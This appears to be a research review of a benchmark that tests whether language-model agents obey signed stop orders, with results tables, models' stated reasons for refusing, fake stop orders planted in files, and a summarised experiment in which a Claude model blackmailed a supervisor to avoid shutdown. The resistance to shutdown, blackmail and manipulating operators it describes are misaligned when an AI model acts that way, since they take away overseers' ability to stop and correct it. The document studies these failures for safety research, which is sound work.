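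The researchers take a record of an agent working through a task, cut it off partway, add a message ordering the agent to stop, and ask the model under test to continue from there. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. It can first request a check of the message's digital signature to confirm that the order came from the operator named in its instructions. Postponing, refusing and issuing more task commands all count as non-compliance. The task commands never run, so the test measures the model's choice, not whether a program halts.

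Biyani and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took 50 recordings from each of three collections:

- SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs to fix in real software
- Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of jobs to do through a command line
- SWE-chat, which consists of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents

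They used six wordings, from "Stop now, please" to a notice that the task had nearly used up its budget, and inserted each at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. These rates leave out replies in which a model neither stopped nor carried on, such as malformed ones. For an operator who needs a definite stop, the rate at which models registered one also matters. On Terminal-Bench it was 90.3% across the models and only 71.5% for DeepSeek.

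The low rates also depend on the signature check. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers sent the same requests as plain text that the model couldn't verify. Separately, they planted a fake stop order in files and query results that the model would read during its work, where the right response was to ignore it. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results:

| Model | Failed to comply, check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a planted order |
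|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that cannot check who sent a shutdown order risks either ignoring its operator or obeying a stranger. Qwen obeyed none of the planted orders but ignored nearly half of the genuine ones, while Gemini obeyed nearly all of the genuine orders and most of the planted ones. Some apparent resistance to shutdown is therefore uncertainty about who is giving the order. The formal models leave out this uncertainty because they assume that everyone knows when someone has pressed the button.

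Doubt about whether the signature was genuine doesn't explain every case of non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the model had verified the signature. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

Some of the apparent defiance was a mistake in using the controls. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures that the researchers could label, the model accepted the order but selected "postpone". For the wording "Stop now, please", the share was 46.2%. Nearly all the failures with that wording came from Qwen, so its 18.2% failure rate probably overstates its unwillingness to stop.

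### Reasons and timing

Biyani and colleagues had another model label the reasons the non-compliant models gave. The priority of the assigned task was the reason in 12.0% of cases on SWE-bench, 22.0% on Terminal-Bench and 25.8% on SWE-chat. Being nearly finished was the reason in another 14.4%, 5.4% and 8.0%, respectively. Suspicion of the request was the most common reason on Terminal-Bench, at 38.6%. In just over half of the failures on SWE-bench, the model gave no reason.

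The reasons models gave for ignoring a stop request varied with its wording. On Terminal-Bench, models that ignored an order about an emergency in another system usually said that it looked fake, while those that ignored a scheduled shutdown most often put the task first. Kimi took a budget warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly, although the message told it to stop at once. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice, but the answers suggest that a stop request can fail because the model misreads it, distrusts it or ranks it below the task. Priority wording directly addresses the ranking problem but does little for a model that doesn't believe the order is real.

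The timing of the failures is a rough check on whether models weigh their work as the report writer does. The report writer's finishing value rises as success becomes more certain, so its reluctance to stop should be greatest near the end. The SWE-bench results fit this pattern, with non-compliance rising from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, and DeepSeek's rate rising from 1.6% to 6.1%. Replies that mentioned being nearly finished also became more common.

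On Terminal-Bench, however, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% just after the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Qwen's rate dropped from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it treated the requests as less suspicious. On SWE-chat, the rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5% throughout. The researchers measured position by counting messages, which is only loosely related to how much work remains. The results give little support for the idea that models in general become harder to stop as they near the end of a task.

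The SWE-chat results deserve the most weight as a guide to ordinary use. Two other models rated how much each transcript looked like a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, about the same as the 0.81 for real conversations, while transcripts from the other two collections scored about 0.95 or more. The ratings don't measure how much the transcripts looked like tests to the tested models themselves, but the SWE-chat recordings at least contain work that developers wanted done. Four of the seven models never failed to comply on SWE-chat.

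DeepSeek V4 Pro's rates in these tests, between 1.7% and 8.5%, are far below the 40% that Concordia AI found without guardrails. The versions of the model may differ, and the tests differ in many ways. For example, Concordia's model could interfere with the shutdown, while the models in *ShutdownMod* could only respond to an order. A model that usually agrees to stop may still interfere with the means of stopping it, so a good score for obedience isn't enough to show that the button is safe.

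### Priority after the request, equality before it

A priority clause, which says that stopping comes before everything else, settles what a model should do once somebody has asked it to stop. Suppose the report-writing agent values stopping at 4 points and reads a vague stop clause as permission to finish anyway, for 10 points. It ignores the request. If the user adds a priority clause, the agent might instead value ignoring the request at −100, and it would then stop.

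The instruction to allow shutdown doesn't change the agent's incentives before anyone asks it to stop. The agent still gains by sending a reassuring note that makes such a request less likely, though it will obey any request that comes anyway.

Priority wording could also create the opposite problem. "Shutdown matters more than anything else" most naturally means that the model should stop if asked. A model that took it to mean that being shut down is the best possible result would value stopping above finishing, and so have a reason to provoke a shutdown request. None of these results shows a model making that mistake, but a careful author would phrase the clause as a condition.

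Users could easily apply equal weighting to the wrong things. If a user tells a model that finishing the task and allowing shutdown are equally important, the model has no way to choose when they conflict. The DeepMind team blamed this ambiguity for the resistance to shutdown. The formal cases instead assign equal value to finishing when there is no shutdown request and stopping when there is one, which is compatible with a strict priority for obeying.

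The experiments support using priority wording to get obedience, at least from models that respond to it as GPT-5 and Gemini did. They don't show that any wording makes a model value stopping and finishing equally. A user could write "don't try to influence whether I ask you to stop", but this just states the previous section's aversion to interference as an instruction, and a model might likewise apply it only to the obvious cases.

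Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect whether a model influences its operator's decision to ask for a stop. A model that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. The Palisade and Fangcun tests let models interfere with a shutdown that was already under way, so they cover whether the button works but not whether a model influences people's decision to press it.

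An Anthropic experiment from 2025, which Thorstad also summarizes, comes closer. A Claude 4 model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Like the report writer with its reassuring note, the model was trying to change a person's decision, but its method was much cruder and the scenario supplied the material for a threat. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports a milder case at OpenAI, in which a model that learned it would be shut down considered a way to restart itself, dropped the idea and alerted the researcher it was assisting.

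Tests of the opposite failure are harder to find, and there may be none that check whether a language model provokes or seeks a stop request. The planted orders in *ShutdownMod* are the closest. Gemini stopped 26 times out of 32, which shows that it obeyed too readily, but it did nothing to cause those orders, so the results are no evidence that it tries to get stopped.

Biyani and colleagues suggest that future tests let agents influence whether and when a shutdown request is sent. A simple test could use the report writer's situation, with a model sending progress notes to a user who can stop the work in only half of the runs. More optimistic notes when the user can stop the work would suggest prevention, and more alarming notes would suggest provocation. Repeating the runs with and without a priority clause would show whether the clause has any effect before the request comes.
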